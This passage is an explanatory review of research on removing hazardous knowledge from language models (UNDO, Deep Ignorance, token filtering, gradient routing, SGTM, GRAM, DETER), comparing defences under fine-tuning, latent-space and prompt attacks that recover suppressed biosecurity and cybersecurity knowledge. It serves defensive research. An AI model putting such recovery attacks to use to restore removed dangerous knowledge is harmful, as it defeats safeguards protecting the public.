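Roger called the results underwhelming because a robustness of 0.5 took about 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch, and he had hoped for near-perfect robustness at 1%. Lee and colleagues warned against treating the percentages as fixed. They had been surprised that full distillation took as much compute as pretraining, and guessed that they might have chosen a poor temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities during distillation, or stopped pretraining too early. If they stopped too early, the baseline used too little compute, and UNDO would look better against a fully trained model. Roger later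 conceded that a short UNDO run could be a useful trial before a compute-intensive distillation.

### The test on Gemma-2-2B

For a more realistic test than their own small models offered, Lee and colleagues took Gemma-2-2B, an open model that Google had trained on two trillion tokens, and tried to remove the knowledge tested by WMDP. The original WMDP texts were difficult to use, apparently because the forget and retain texts differ in many incidental ways, which lets a model satisfy the unlearning loss without losing the tested knowledge. So they had a Gemini model turn both kinds of text into questions and answers of the same form. They then suppressed the knowledge with MaxEnt or RMU and applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and β = 0, which shrank every weight to three quarters of its value and added no noise.

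Lee and colleagues count seven attack settings, though their list has eight entries. The attacker trains on WMDP texts, on the questions and answers, or on a mixture with Wikipedia, in short or long passages and at various learning rates. In some settings the attacker also shrinks the weights by 5% before training. This made RepNoise, which had held up better against other attacks, much easier to break. For each defence, they report the attack that recovered the most.

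UNDO slowed relearning with both MaxEnt and RMU, on both biosecurity and cybersecurity. But MMLU was also 4.88% lower on average, so the repaired models are not matched pairs with their teachers. A model with weaker general abilities might relearn anything more slowly. This is a serious worry because several other methods reached a similar balance between MMLU and resistance without UNDO's long repair. UNDO had a clear lead in the small models, but here it was among the best compromises on biosecurity and only competitive on cybersecurity.

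Lee and colleagues blame a shortage of distillation data. At α = 0.6, repair took about 35% of the pretraining corpus in the language setting and 20% in arithmetic. For Gemma they had 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the original amount, mostly from Wikipedia and educational web pages. That was too little to repair heavier damage:

| α (β = 0) | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
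| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, the setting that worked well in the small models, Gemma's MMLU score stayed at chance. The explanation is plausible, but because the repair failed, the table can't show that a successful one would preserve the resistance.

Longer distillation would test this directly. Experimenters could keep the teacher, α = 0.6 and the attacks fixed, and raise the amount of text from 300 million tokens to 3 billion, 30 billion and beyond. If too little data was the problem, MMLU should return to the teacher's level while relearning stays slow. If relearning speeds up as MMLU recovers, general damage accounted for some of the resistance. Using 35% of Gemma's training corpus would take 700 billion tokens, about 2,300 times as many as it had. A run took around seven hours on one H200 processor, so a 700-billion-token run would take some 16,000 processor-hours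 if the time grows in proportion, which a large developer could afford but few academic groups could.

Lee and colleagues also suspect that the original corpus is broader than their substitute. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by taking a model whose pretraining data is public and distilling it on equal amounts of original and substitute text.

### Whether robust unlearning can be cheap

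Bruce Lee draws a much broader conclusion from this work, arguing that robust removal takes resources in proportion to how much learned structure has to change. The search for a robust unlearning method that needs few resources may therefore be misguided, in his view. He thinks a certain amount of damage to the model is necessary but doesn't guarantee robustness, and that the best opportunity for robust removal is the distillation developers already do to make models cheaper to run. He allows for an exception if models one day become sparse and fully interpretable.

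UNDO's results partly support his view, since more resistance did take more computation. But UNDO shrinks every weight by the same factor, including those unrelated to Korean, and much of the distillation goes into repairing abilities that nobody wanted to lose. The results therefore measure the computation needed when the damage is indiscriminate. Roger guesses that better-aimed noise could produce near-perfect robustness with 1% of the pretraining compute, and Lee and colleagues agree that targeting is promising. If isolated facts are easier to locate than broad skills, as Lee suspects, removing a few hundred facts about pathogens might take a very different amount of compute from removing a language.

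No independent replication of Unlearn-and-Distill seems to have appeared by October 2026. Several newer methods reportedly improve resistance without a new network. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) keeps RMU and NPO but changes the optimiser, the procedure that turns the loss into weight updates. A zeroth-order optimiser estimates each update's direction by comparing losses at slightly different weights instead of calculating derivatives. On the WMDP biosecurity questions, it looked worse than its rivals before the attack but better afterwards. A hybrid that alternates between this and an ordinary optimiser gave the best overall balance. The choice of optimiser therefore changed the resistance without a rebuilt network, which is evidence against a strict reading of Lee's claim.

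*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that, with disruption to the rest of Llama-3.1-8B limited to 0.1%, its method was 30 times as robust as GradDiff and Circuit Breakers, an earlier technique that redirects internal activations. The attack followed Deeb and Roger's split test. The ratio needs some caution because any ratio to a baseline with hardly any resistance will be large, and the evaluation used only about 41 held-out questions, a fifth of the 203 on cybersecurity. An accuracy near 30% on so few questions has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Xiao and colleagues also report less recovery from the same starting forget accuracy when they add their method, again without a new network.

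These results make it hard to argue that every low-compute method fails, but they do not refute Lee and colleagues' claim about a determined attacker. Lee and colleagues give the attacker millions of tokens and have an oracle for comparison. Nobody has released a Llama-3.1-8B trained without the WMDP material, so claims about that model lack this baseline. Running CIR or Xiao and colleagues' method on the small Korean and arithmetic models, which already have oracles, would allow a comparison with UNDO under the same attack.

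## Filtering pretraining data compared with suppression after training

No oracle exists for Llama-3.1-8B, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came close to making one for a model of similar size in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, one on ordinary text and the others on text from which they had filtered most of the biology that WMDP tests. They also fine-tuned the finished unfiltered model to suppress the same knowledge. The filtered models are not perfect oracles, because filters miss some documents, but they allow a comparison, under the same attacks, between a model that never learned most of the material and one that learned it and then stopped showing it.

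### The blocklist and the classifier

Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text. The last 50 billion were used for annealing, a short final stage with more specialised text, about 30% of it academic papers and encyclopaedia articles. Filtering leaves less text, so some of the remaining documents were used twice to train the filtered models on the same total. All other settings were the same, so any difference between a filtered and an unfiltered model comes from the data or from chance variation between runs.

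The first filter is a keyword blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues used a large language model to extract technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary text from 15,231 papers in the WMDP forget corpus. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of these terms. In a labelled test, it caught 98% of the documents it should have, but when the test included web pages, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

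A classifier can keep some of those harmless documents in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small model suited to sorting text, on 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier estimates the probability that a flagged document contains the unwanted knowledge, and the pipeline removes the document if the estimate for any part of it exceeds about 1%. They set the threshold this low because they preferred losing harmless text to missing harmful text. Filtering added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training, even with the classifier in use throughout.

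The strong filter uses only the blocklist, and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter is the same during pretraining but adds the classifier during annealing, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. The training of the two filtered models therefore differs only during annealing, the last eleventh of training.

A much lighter filter also has a large effect. O'Brien and colleagues trained another model using the classifier in both phases, with its threshold raised to 50%, which removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents. This model's score on one of the two WMDP tests described below fell by 7.0 points, compared with 11.9 for the strong filter. Much of the knowledge seems to come from a small set of easily recognised documents.

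Some commercial developers already reported filtering their data for safety when EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published *Deep Ignorance*. According to a blog post on the study, none of these developers described their methods, how much data they removed or what effect it had. EleutherAI has released the study's models, so other researchers can attack them too.

### Circuit breaking

For suppression after training, O'Brien and colleagues chose circuit breaking, which had resisted tampering best in an earlier comparison. It fine-tunes the model so that text about the unwanted subject no longer produces the activations it used to. If h₀ is the original activation at some layer and h the new one, a common form of the loss is

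L = E_forget[ max(0, cos(h, h₀)) ] + E_retain[ ‖h − h₀‖ ].

The first term falls to zero once the new activation is at right angles to the old one. The second term keeps activations on harmless text unchanged. RMU pushes activations on all forget text towards one random direction, whereas circuit breaking allows any direction unrelated to the original.

O'Brien and colleagues applied the loss at six of the model's 32 layers and trained only LoRA adapters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices with few parameters. The model then computes with W + BA. W still contains everything the unfiltered model learned in pretraining, so an attacker may only have to find weight changes that cancel the correction.

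A second version adds latent adversarial training, or LAT. Before each update, an adversary searches for a small change δ to the hidden activations that makes the model give the unwanted answers after all. The update then trains the weights θ to hold up against that change:

min_θ max_δ L(θ, δ).

The LAT adversary took four search steps for every training step. LAT trains a model to withstand interference with its activations, so any protection against changes to the weights is a side effect. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR, an adversarial meta-learning method, because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate to train.

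### How closely the clean scores match

The models faced two versions of the biology questions in WMDP. The multiple-choice version has 868 questions and leaves out those that other models could answer from the choices alone. The cloze version has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the list of choices. Instead, the examiner scores each answer a to a question q separately, by

s(a) = (1/|a|) · Σ_i log p(a_i | q, a_1, …, a_(i−1)),

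where a_i is the i-th token of the answer and |a| is its length. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice, so chance is still 25%.

The page on which the group released the baseline model, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, gives these clean scores:

| Model | WMDP multiple choice | WMDP cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
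| Circuit breaking | 29.49% | 29.09% | 43.61% | 54.11% |
| Circuit breaking + LAT | 27.42% | 24.44% | 42.73% | 56.43% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Strong filter + circuit breaking + LAT | 27.76% | 23.98% | 42.08% | 56.60% |

The four general tests are MMLU, two tests of common sense, and LAMBADA, in which a model must predict the last word of a passage. The models have similar general ability, and some differences between their averages look more meaningful than they are. Nearly all of the weak filter's apparent gain over the unfiltered model comes from LAMBADA, but the unfiltered model's own LAMBADA score moved by 16 points between pretraining and annealing. The drop for plain circuit breaking comes mostly from a five-point loss on one common-sense test.

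The strong filter and circuit breaking with LAT have the same score on the cloze questions but are eight points apart on multiple choice. O'Brien and colleagues describe circuit breaking as slightly better on multiple choice, but with 868 questions the standard error of the difference is only about two points, so the gap is real. The two models are therefore a matched pair only on the cloze questions.

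Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions does not explain the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice items from other subjects, and both rose by about two points on WMDP. A filtered model may still rule out some answers using the general biology it kept. Circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes any text on the subject, including the answer choices, which would make ruling out answers harder.

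The table contains a much more closely matched pair, though O'Brien and colleagues do not single it out. After circuit breaking with LAT, the clean scores of the unfiltered and strongly filtered models differ by less than 0.7 points in every column. Both models went through the same suppression, so the only difference between them is whether they learned the material during pretraining.

### Fine-tuning on the subject and on Wikipedia

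The main attack fine-tuned each model on the WMDP forget corpus for two passes, or 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues ran this attack four times per model, twice updating every weight and twice using LoRA, and averaged the results. One run took about 17 hours on two processors, roughly 0.2% of the processor-hours needed for pretraining.

The filtered models resisted this attack better than either version of circuit breaking, on both multiple-choice and cloze questions. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model left its resistance to fine-tuning about the same or slightly better. So the filtered model in the close pair above keeps the resistance that filtering gives, while the unfiltered model is as vulnerable as one with circuit breaking alone. The results are plotted as curves without a table of values, so they don't give recovery fractions.

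This attack is a demanding test for a filtered model because the fine-tuning corpus includes papers that specialists used to write WMDP questions, so some of the text can teach the model answers it never had. The second attack, benign fine-tuning, avoids this problem. O'Brien and colleagues kept the same settings but trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking rapidly stopped working, with or without LAT, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

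The circuit-broken models must therefore still have had the knowledge in their weights. They had the same cloze scores as the filtered models but were clearly less resistant to tampering.

Exactly how much tampering the filtered models can withstand is less certain. O'Brien and colleagues tuned their attacks but report fine-tuning at only one learning rate, 0.00002, whereas Lee and colleagues took the worst case over ten learning rates. O'Brien and colleagues also average over four runs, which overstates a defence's strength because an attacker would keep the most successful run. These choices probably don't reverse the comparison, since the same attack easily defeated circuit breaking, but a wider search might break the filtered models sooner.

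O'Brien and colleagues say that filtering withstands more than ten times as many attack steps as earlier safeguards, most of which failed within a few hundred. Step counts are only roughly comparable, however, because some earlier studies used larger batches. Measured by steps multiplied by batch size, the attack on the filtered models was 2.5 times as large as the largest earlier one.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, and anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than compute, and point out that WMDP and its datasets cost over $200,000 to make. That figure is weak support, both because it includes the cost of writing the questions and because the forget corpus consists of published papers. Material on genuinely dangerous methods may be much harder to assemble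 than this proxy corpus, but the experiment did not test that.

### Answers in the prompt

Filtering keeps facts out of the weights, but it doesn't stop a model from using facts that appear in its context. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a paper in the forget corpus. In the closed-book version, the model sees only the question. In the open-book version, it also sees the abstract, which contains the answer. This is much like giving the model a search tool.

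When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well. Filtered models with circuit breaking did not do well even though the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking interferes with how the model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from.

Each defence therefore partly compensates for the other's weakness. Fine-tuning a filtered model with circuit breaking can undo the interference, but the model still lacks the facts. If an attacker instead supplies the facts in the prompt, the interference remains. When O'Brien and colleagues combined the two attacks, fine-tuning the model and then giving it the abstract, every defence failed. This is what we would expect if fine-tuning defeats circuit breaking and the prompt supplies the facts that filtering removed.

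In a latent-space attack, the attacker leaves the weights unchanged and searches for a disturbance of the hidden activations that makes the model answer correctly. O'Brien and colleagues optimised one disturbance on 32 questions and applied it to the rest. It worked surprisingly well against filtered models on multiple-choice questions but not on cloze questions. They suspect that it gave the models a general ability to pick the right option, which doesn't help when there are no options to compare. Circuit breaking with LAT resisted the attack better than filtering on multiple-choice questions, as one might expect since LAT trains the model against such disturbances, but filtering resisted it better on cloze questions.

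The better defence also depended on the prompt. Circuit breaking did better than filtering when the prompt began with 16 solved questions, but filtering did better on average when it began with a string of tokens optimised to draw out correct answers. Combining the two made the models more resistant to the solved questions and to latent-space attacks.

So the models can't be ranked in a single order of resistance. A filtered model resists fine-tuning far better than a circuit-broken one but is weaker against some prompts. Combining these results into one score requires deciding how much each attack should count, which depends on what an attacker can do. Fine-tuning has to count heavily for models with open weights, since nobody can prevent it. A company that keeps its weights private might care more about prompts, and could even welcome a filtered model's ability to use supplied facts. O'Brien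 and colleagues suggest that such a company could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge.

Adding plain circuit breaking to the strong filter reduced multiple-choice accuracy to 25.00%, exactly chance, but also lowered MMLU from 43.21% to 39.45%. Adding LAT as well weakened the suppression slightly but recovered most of the lost general ability.

### Knowledge, falsehoods and bad behaviour

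O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen filtering by teaching the model falsehoods. They used a language model to rewrite the forget corpus with wrong details, then added the result to the training data for a filtered model's annealing phase. This slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions, but on other tests the false documents were more likely to raise the model's score than to lower it. One possible reason is that even incorrect text makes a model better at guessing if it uses the subject's vocabulary.

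Filtering also appears to work less well for behaviour than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two 1.7-billion-parameter models trained by other researchers, one of them on data without toxic and harmful text, to comply with harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt, and it was easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. They propose that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge because that knowledge appears in only a small share of the training text, whereas a model can become rude or willing to help with anything without such a specific source. The idea is plausible and fits Lee and colleagues' results with filtered data, but the evidence on behaviour comes from one pair of small models with a different filter.

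### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole text. If a history of a royal court has two sentences on how doctors treated the king's fever, the filter either discards the history or lets the medical content through. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, aiming to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology, a related subject.

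To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to one topic. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. The label could spread to neighbouring tokens, so it covered phrases as well as keywords. Labelling a whole corpus this way would take too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier to predict the labels.

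The simpler of their two methods is loss masking. Training minimises

L = −Σ_t m_t · log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)),

where m_t is 0 if token x_t is medical and 1 otherwise. The model never trains to predict a medical token but still reads it as context for later ones, and may learn something from that. The other method, removal, also replaces each medical token in the context with a placeholder. This hides the material completely but leaves gaps in the text.

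Rathi and Radford varied the share of text they filtered from 3% to 50% in models with 521 million parameters. For the same damage to medical prediction, token filtering damaged biology prediction less than document filtering did. This advantage was greatest in their largest models. When tokens were removed, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

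The 7,000 figure is a rough estimate, because it seems to come from extending a trend line past the smallest model. Rathi and Radford scaled training data with model size, so computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, and their largest model took about 870 times as much computation as their smallest. An unfiltered model with a 7,000th of the largest model's computation would be well below that range. The advantage of token filtering doesn't depend on this figure, since the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical examination questions, with little loss elsewhere.

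Rathi and Radford attacked each model by fine-tuning it on medical papers from PubMed, using the learning rate that worked fastest for that model. They counted the tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model at predicting such papers. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking took 3 times as many, and removal took 13 times as many. Before the attack, however, RMU had worsened medical prediction much more than any of the filters had, so on clean scores alone the weakest defence would have looked like the strongest.

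Rathi and Radford found that removal did not make a model harder to control on the missing subject, although a filtered model might be expected not to recognise what it should refuse. After training to decline medical questions, the model with removal declined them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model with document filtering learned the distinction poorly and refused almost as many ordinary requests as medical ones.

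### How large is the advantage of filtering?

Document filtering beat RMU by only a factor of 1.5 in this experiment, far from the factor of ten in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a modest advantage for token filtering too. They trained models with up to about one billion parameters on the same kind of data, again with medicine as the subject to forget, and ran a similar PubMed attack. They also applied RMU to a model that had already gone through document filtering. At the largest size, the results were:

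| Method | Rise in loss on correct medical answers, before the attack | PubMed tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering + RMU | 4.69 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering (removal) | 3.04 | 230,000 |

Adding RMU to the filtered model made the removal of knowledge look far more thorough, but the fine-tuning attack needed only 50% more tokens to undo it. This agrees with O'Brien and colleagues, who found that suppression adds little to a filtered model's resistance to fine-tuning, though its effect against other attacks may differ. Token filtering had the same effect on general loss as RMU and looked less thorough before the attack, but it lasted longer under fine-tuning.

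The table also partly conflicts with Rathi and Radford's results. Removal took 2.2 times as many tokens to undo as document filtering here, whereas their figures imply a factor of almost nine. Their model was nearly twice as large, and the gap grows with model size in both studies. The two studies also removed different amounts of text. Glarou and Jaggi filtered tokens at a higher rate for their largest model than for the smaller ones, which may account for part of the growth they observed.

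The absolute numbers are more troubling for filtering. A model that had lost a fifth of its training text caught up after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues attacked with 305 million and still saw resistance. The two studies measured recovery differently, which probably explains part of the gap. Average loss on PubMed papers depends on every token, including set phrases, the layout of an abstract and common technical words, and a model can learn these from a few dozen papers. WMDP tests knowledge of particular findings, most of which a few dozen papers would not mention. Medicine is also a far broader subject than the biology in WMDP, so a filter leaves more of it in other documents.

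If that explanation is right, the medical models should match the unfiltered model's loss long before they match its accuracy on examination questions. Researchers could test this by continuing the PubMed attack and recording both loss and accuracy. They could also run the attack in reverse on the released 6.9-billion-parameter models, measuring loss on held-out papers from the WMDP corpus as well as accuracy. If a filtered model reached the unfiltered model's loss within a few hundred steps but still could not answer the questions after 10,000, that would reconcile the two sets of results.

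## Confining or suppressing a domain during pretraining

A filter has to find the unwanted text, and anything it misses stays in the training data. Some newer methods keep the text and change how the network learns from it. They may confine the domain to a few weights and delete these afterwards, or repeatedly train the network to do worse on the domain during pretraining. Both approaches expose the network to the material, so they test whether tamper resistance requires excluding it from training.

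### Gradient routing

The idea of confinement comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. In each training step, a network first predicts the next token in a forward pass. A backward pass then computes gradients, which show how each weight should change to reduce the error. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass alone and blocks some of the gradients. Where the network has an activation a, the code substitutes

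a′ = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. Since a′ always equals a, the prediction stays the same. If m is 1, training proceeds as usual. If m is 0, no learning signal passes back through that activation.

Cloud and colleagues applied this to a model with 28 million parameters and a set of children's stories. The model had to forget stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands, which made up 20% of the data. They call the procedure Expand, Route, Ablate:

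1. Add new neurons to certain layers.
2. Train the whole model from scratch, but on selected tokens in the forget stories, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes to below zero. The new neurons then do most of the learning.
3. Delete the new neurons and fine-tune briefly on other stories to repair the damage.

When every forget story had a label, filtering was the most robust defence against retraining on 64 forget stories. Routing was only as robust as RMU after Cloud and colleagues accounted for the general harm routing did to the model. When some labels were missing, routing beat filtering before and after retraining, but performance on the other stories got worse.

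### Reserving weights for the domain

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version, Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. It reserves a few attention heads and feed-forward units in every block of the network for the unwanted domain. Each training example then gets one of three treatments:

| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
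| Labelled as the unwanted domain | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other text | Reserved weights set to zero | All the other weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |

During training on other text, the developer holds the reserved weights at zero so that the network learns to work without them. When pretraining ends, the developer sets them to zero permanently.

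The original version of gradient routing blocks gradients at the activations, which alters the gradients that reach earlier layers and still lets forget text change some weights that the developer keeps. SGTM computes every gradient normally, then discards those for the weights outside the reserved part. The difference between the two methods was large when Shilov and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia. The original version ended training with about the same losses as a filtered model had 20% of the way through.

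### Why unlabelled text can still end up in the deleted part

A classifier will miss some of the unwanted text, and SGTM lets that text change any weight. Cloud and colleagues suggest that most of what the network learns from it still ends up in the reserved weights, which they call absorption. The reserved weights first learn some features of the domain from labelled examples. They are also active on unlabelled text, so they help predict the examples that the classifier missed, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct.

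This could work because the loss gradient shrinks as the network's predictions improve. At each position, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability that the network gives to that token. If the reserved weights raise p from 0.01 to 0.90, the size of this derivative falls from 0.99 to 0.10, and the other weights get a much weaker training signal to learn the same thing.

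Cloud and colleagues found signs of absorption in a model with 303 million parameters. They routed only the token for "California" to one dimension of the model's internal representation, but tokens for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento also became associated with that dimension. DEMix, an older design that keeps the module for the forget text switched off while the model trains on unlabelled text, did not show the effect. This fits the explanation for absorption, which requires the module to be active.

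Shilov and colleagues measured how much a model learns about a domain outside the reserved weights. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of 965,000 to 144 million leakage, which is 0.7% here. For a filter that missed the same text, leakage would be 100% by definition. Leakage in their method fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

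These leakage figures probably make SGTM look somewhat better than it is. Deleting weights can push the probabilities of Spanish tokens unnaturally low. Shilov and colleagues adjust the logits to correct for this elsewhere, but not here. Leakage is also a clean score, so it doesn't measure how quickly the model would relearn Spanish under fine-tuning.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

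To test SGTM with realistic labelling errors, Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled the articles, and those it classed as biology contained 3.7% of the tokens. SGTM reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each block for biology.

The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, where more biology is likely to appear. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the unfiltered one, so they saw more text on other subjects.

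Shilov and colleagues convert each loss into the share of the unfiltered model's training compute that would produce the same loss. A low share for biology therefore means strong forgetting:

| Method | General knowledge | Related sciences | Biology | Fine-tuning steps to regain the unfiltered model's biology loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 110% | 93% | 5% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 115% | 33% | 4% | 350 |
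| SGTM | 95% | 62% | 1% | 350 |

The clean scores do not match. SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter and kept more knowledge of related sciences than the strict filter, but it lost some general knowledge. Its 1% figure for biology is an extrapolation, since the smallest model used for the conversion had about 1.8% of the largest model's compute.

The attack fine-tuned all the weights on equal amounts of biology and other text. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU regained the unfiltered model's loss in 50 steps, while the SGTM model took 350, seven times as long. SGTM was as resistant as filtering. All the step counts are multiples of 25, so the difference between 325 and 350 may only reflect the interval between measurements.

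SGTM's weaker general knowledge might have slowed its relearning, so Shilov and colleagues attacked earlier filtered-model checkpoints whose general losses were close to SGTM's. SGTM took about as long to break as the weakly filtered model, but its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

In 350 steps, the attacker used 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds as many as the whole corpus contains. A model therefore has to relearn much of the subject after either filtering or SGTM.

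### Letting some of the domain into the shared weights

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends this work with a method called GRAM. GRAM adds a small module to each layer for every restricted domain, so a developer can switch domains on or off in one trained model. Training on text from a restricted domain always updates that domain's module. It also updates the network's shared core with a set probability (30% in an experiment on children's stories).

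The stories had topic labels, and the models had to forget some topics. Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on the forgotten topics. Their scores show how much of the ordinary model's training would give the same loss, with 1 meaning equal to that model:

| Method | Other stories | Forgotten topics, before the attack | Forgotten topics, after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
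| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Filtering and GRAM have nearly the same clean scores and nearly the same resistance. MaxEnt, applied after ordinary pretraining, nearly matches filtering's clean scores but not its resistance. It scores the same as filtering on the other stories, and its clean forget score is only slightly higher, a difference within its error margin of 0.06. However, the attack restored almost everything MaxEnt had removed.

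The result for GRAM is more informative about exposure. Its core weights trained on almost a third of the forget batches, yet relearned no faster than weights that had never seen those topics. A model can therefore resist fine-tuning as well as a filtered one without having been shielded from the material. The evidence comes from small models and simple stories, but GRAM also stayed close to filtering on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, in models with up to five billion parameters. (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes gradient routing in models with up to 32 billion, but in adapters added to a finished model.)

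When half of the training data had no labels, models trained with GRAM forgot far more than models trained with filtering. Before any attack, models with 800 million parameters scored 0.60 on the forgotten domains with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering.

### Gradient ascent during pretraining

DETER, the method that Glarou and Jaggi propose, reserves no weights. It starts with filtering, which removes the most medical documents until 20% of the corpus has gone. An ordinary pretraining step on the remaining text is

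θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(θ; B),

where θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate, ℓ for the loss on the next token and B for a batch of retained text. Once every 50 steps, DETER also takes a step in the opposite direction on a batch B_F of medical text:

θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ(θ; B_F).

This is gradient ascent. The formulas leave out the optimiser's adjustments. The factor c sets the strength of the suppression, and was 5 in most of the main models and 3 in the largest. B_F comes from the most medical of the documents that the filter removed, so the model is trained on these documents only to predict them badly. The extra steps add about 2% to pretraining compute.

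Glarou and Jaggi measure resistance by the number of PubMed tokens, N, that an attacker needs to bring a model's loss on held-out PubMed papers down to that of the unfiltered model. The attacker uses whichever learning rate reaches this target fastest. They then divide N by the number needed for the filtered model. Unlike the recovery fraction, which shows how much an attack of a given size restores, this ratio compares the attack sizes needed to reach a fixed level of recovery.

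DETER needed 3 times as many tokens as filtering at 113 million parameters, 4 times at 224 million, 14 times at 521 million and 20 times at about one billion. By this measure it is clearly more resistant than filtering, but its absolute resistance is still low, since the largest DETER model needed only 2.09 million tokens, or about 51 steps. The filtered model needed two or three steps, so one more would reduce the ratio from 20 to about 15.

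### What reaching the unfiltered model's loss means

A model can reach the target PubMed loss without regaining the medical knowledge. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's before the attack. When the attack had brought its PubMed loss down to the unfiltered model's, the gap on medical questions was 1.54.

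This supports the earlier suggestion that filtered medical models catch up quickly because they learn the style of PubMed papers. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so it had not specialised in that style either, and its PubMed loss was easy to match. In the Wikipedia experiment, by contrast, the unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of articles as the test, and the filtered models needed at least 85 million tokens of biology to catch up.

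When DETER reached the PubMed target, it still had a gap of 2.32 on medical questions. This was larger than the filtered model's gap but almost the same as the 2.34 for token-level filtering. Glarou and Jaggi also continued the attack on their two largest models well beyond that point. DETER stayed worse at medical questions than the filtered model, but by the end it was no worse than the model with token-level filtering. DETER's advantage in resisting the recovery of medical knowledge is therefore smaller than the ratios of 14 and 20 suggest.

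### Why DETER resists more than filtering

The clean scores of DETER and filtering are far from matched. This table compares models with 521 million parameters, and gives each loss as the difference from the unfiltered model:

| Method | General text | Medical answers | PubMed papers | PubMed tokens to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | −0.02 | +1.37 | +0.23 | 120,000 |
| Filtering + RMU | +0.04 | +5.10 | +3.28 | 160,000 |
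| DETER | +0.04 | +4.79 | +11.10 | 1,580,000 |

DETER and RMU are much closer to each other. Both models were trained on the same filtered corpus, and they have the same general loss and similar losses on medical answers. RMU looks slightly more thorough on those answers, but DETER took ten times as many tokens to undo. Only the PubMed loss, where DETER starts much further from the target, keeps them from being a matched pair.

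A bad starting loss alone doesn't guarantee resistance, as another of Glarou and Jaggi's experiments shows. An optimiser keeps a running record of past gradients, and DETER normally keeps separate records for pretraining and suppression. In a model with 113 million parameters and weaker suppression, sharing one record increased the rise in PubMed loss from 0.47 to 10.99. Resistance hardly changed, at 1.62 times that of filtering instead of 1.66. The extra loss vanished in the first few steps of the attack. (Sharing also ruined the model's predictions on biology.)

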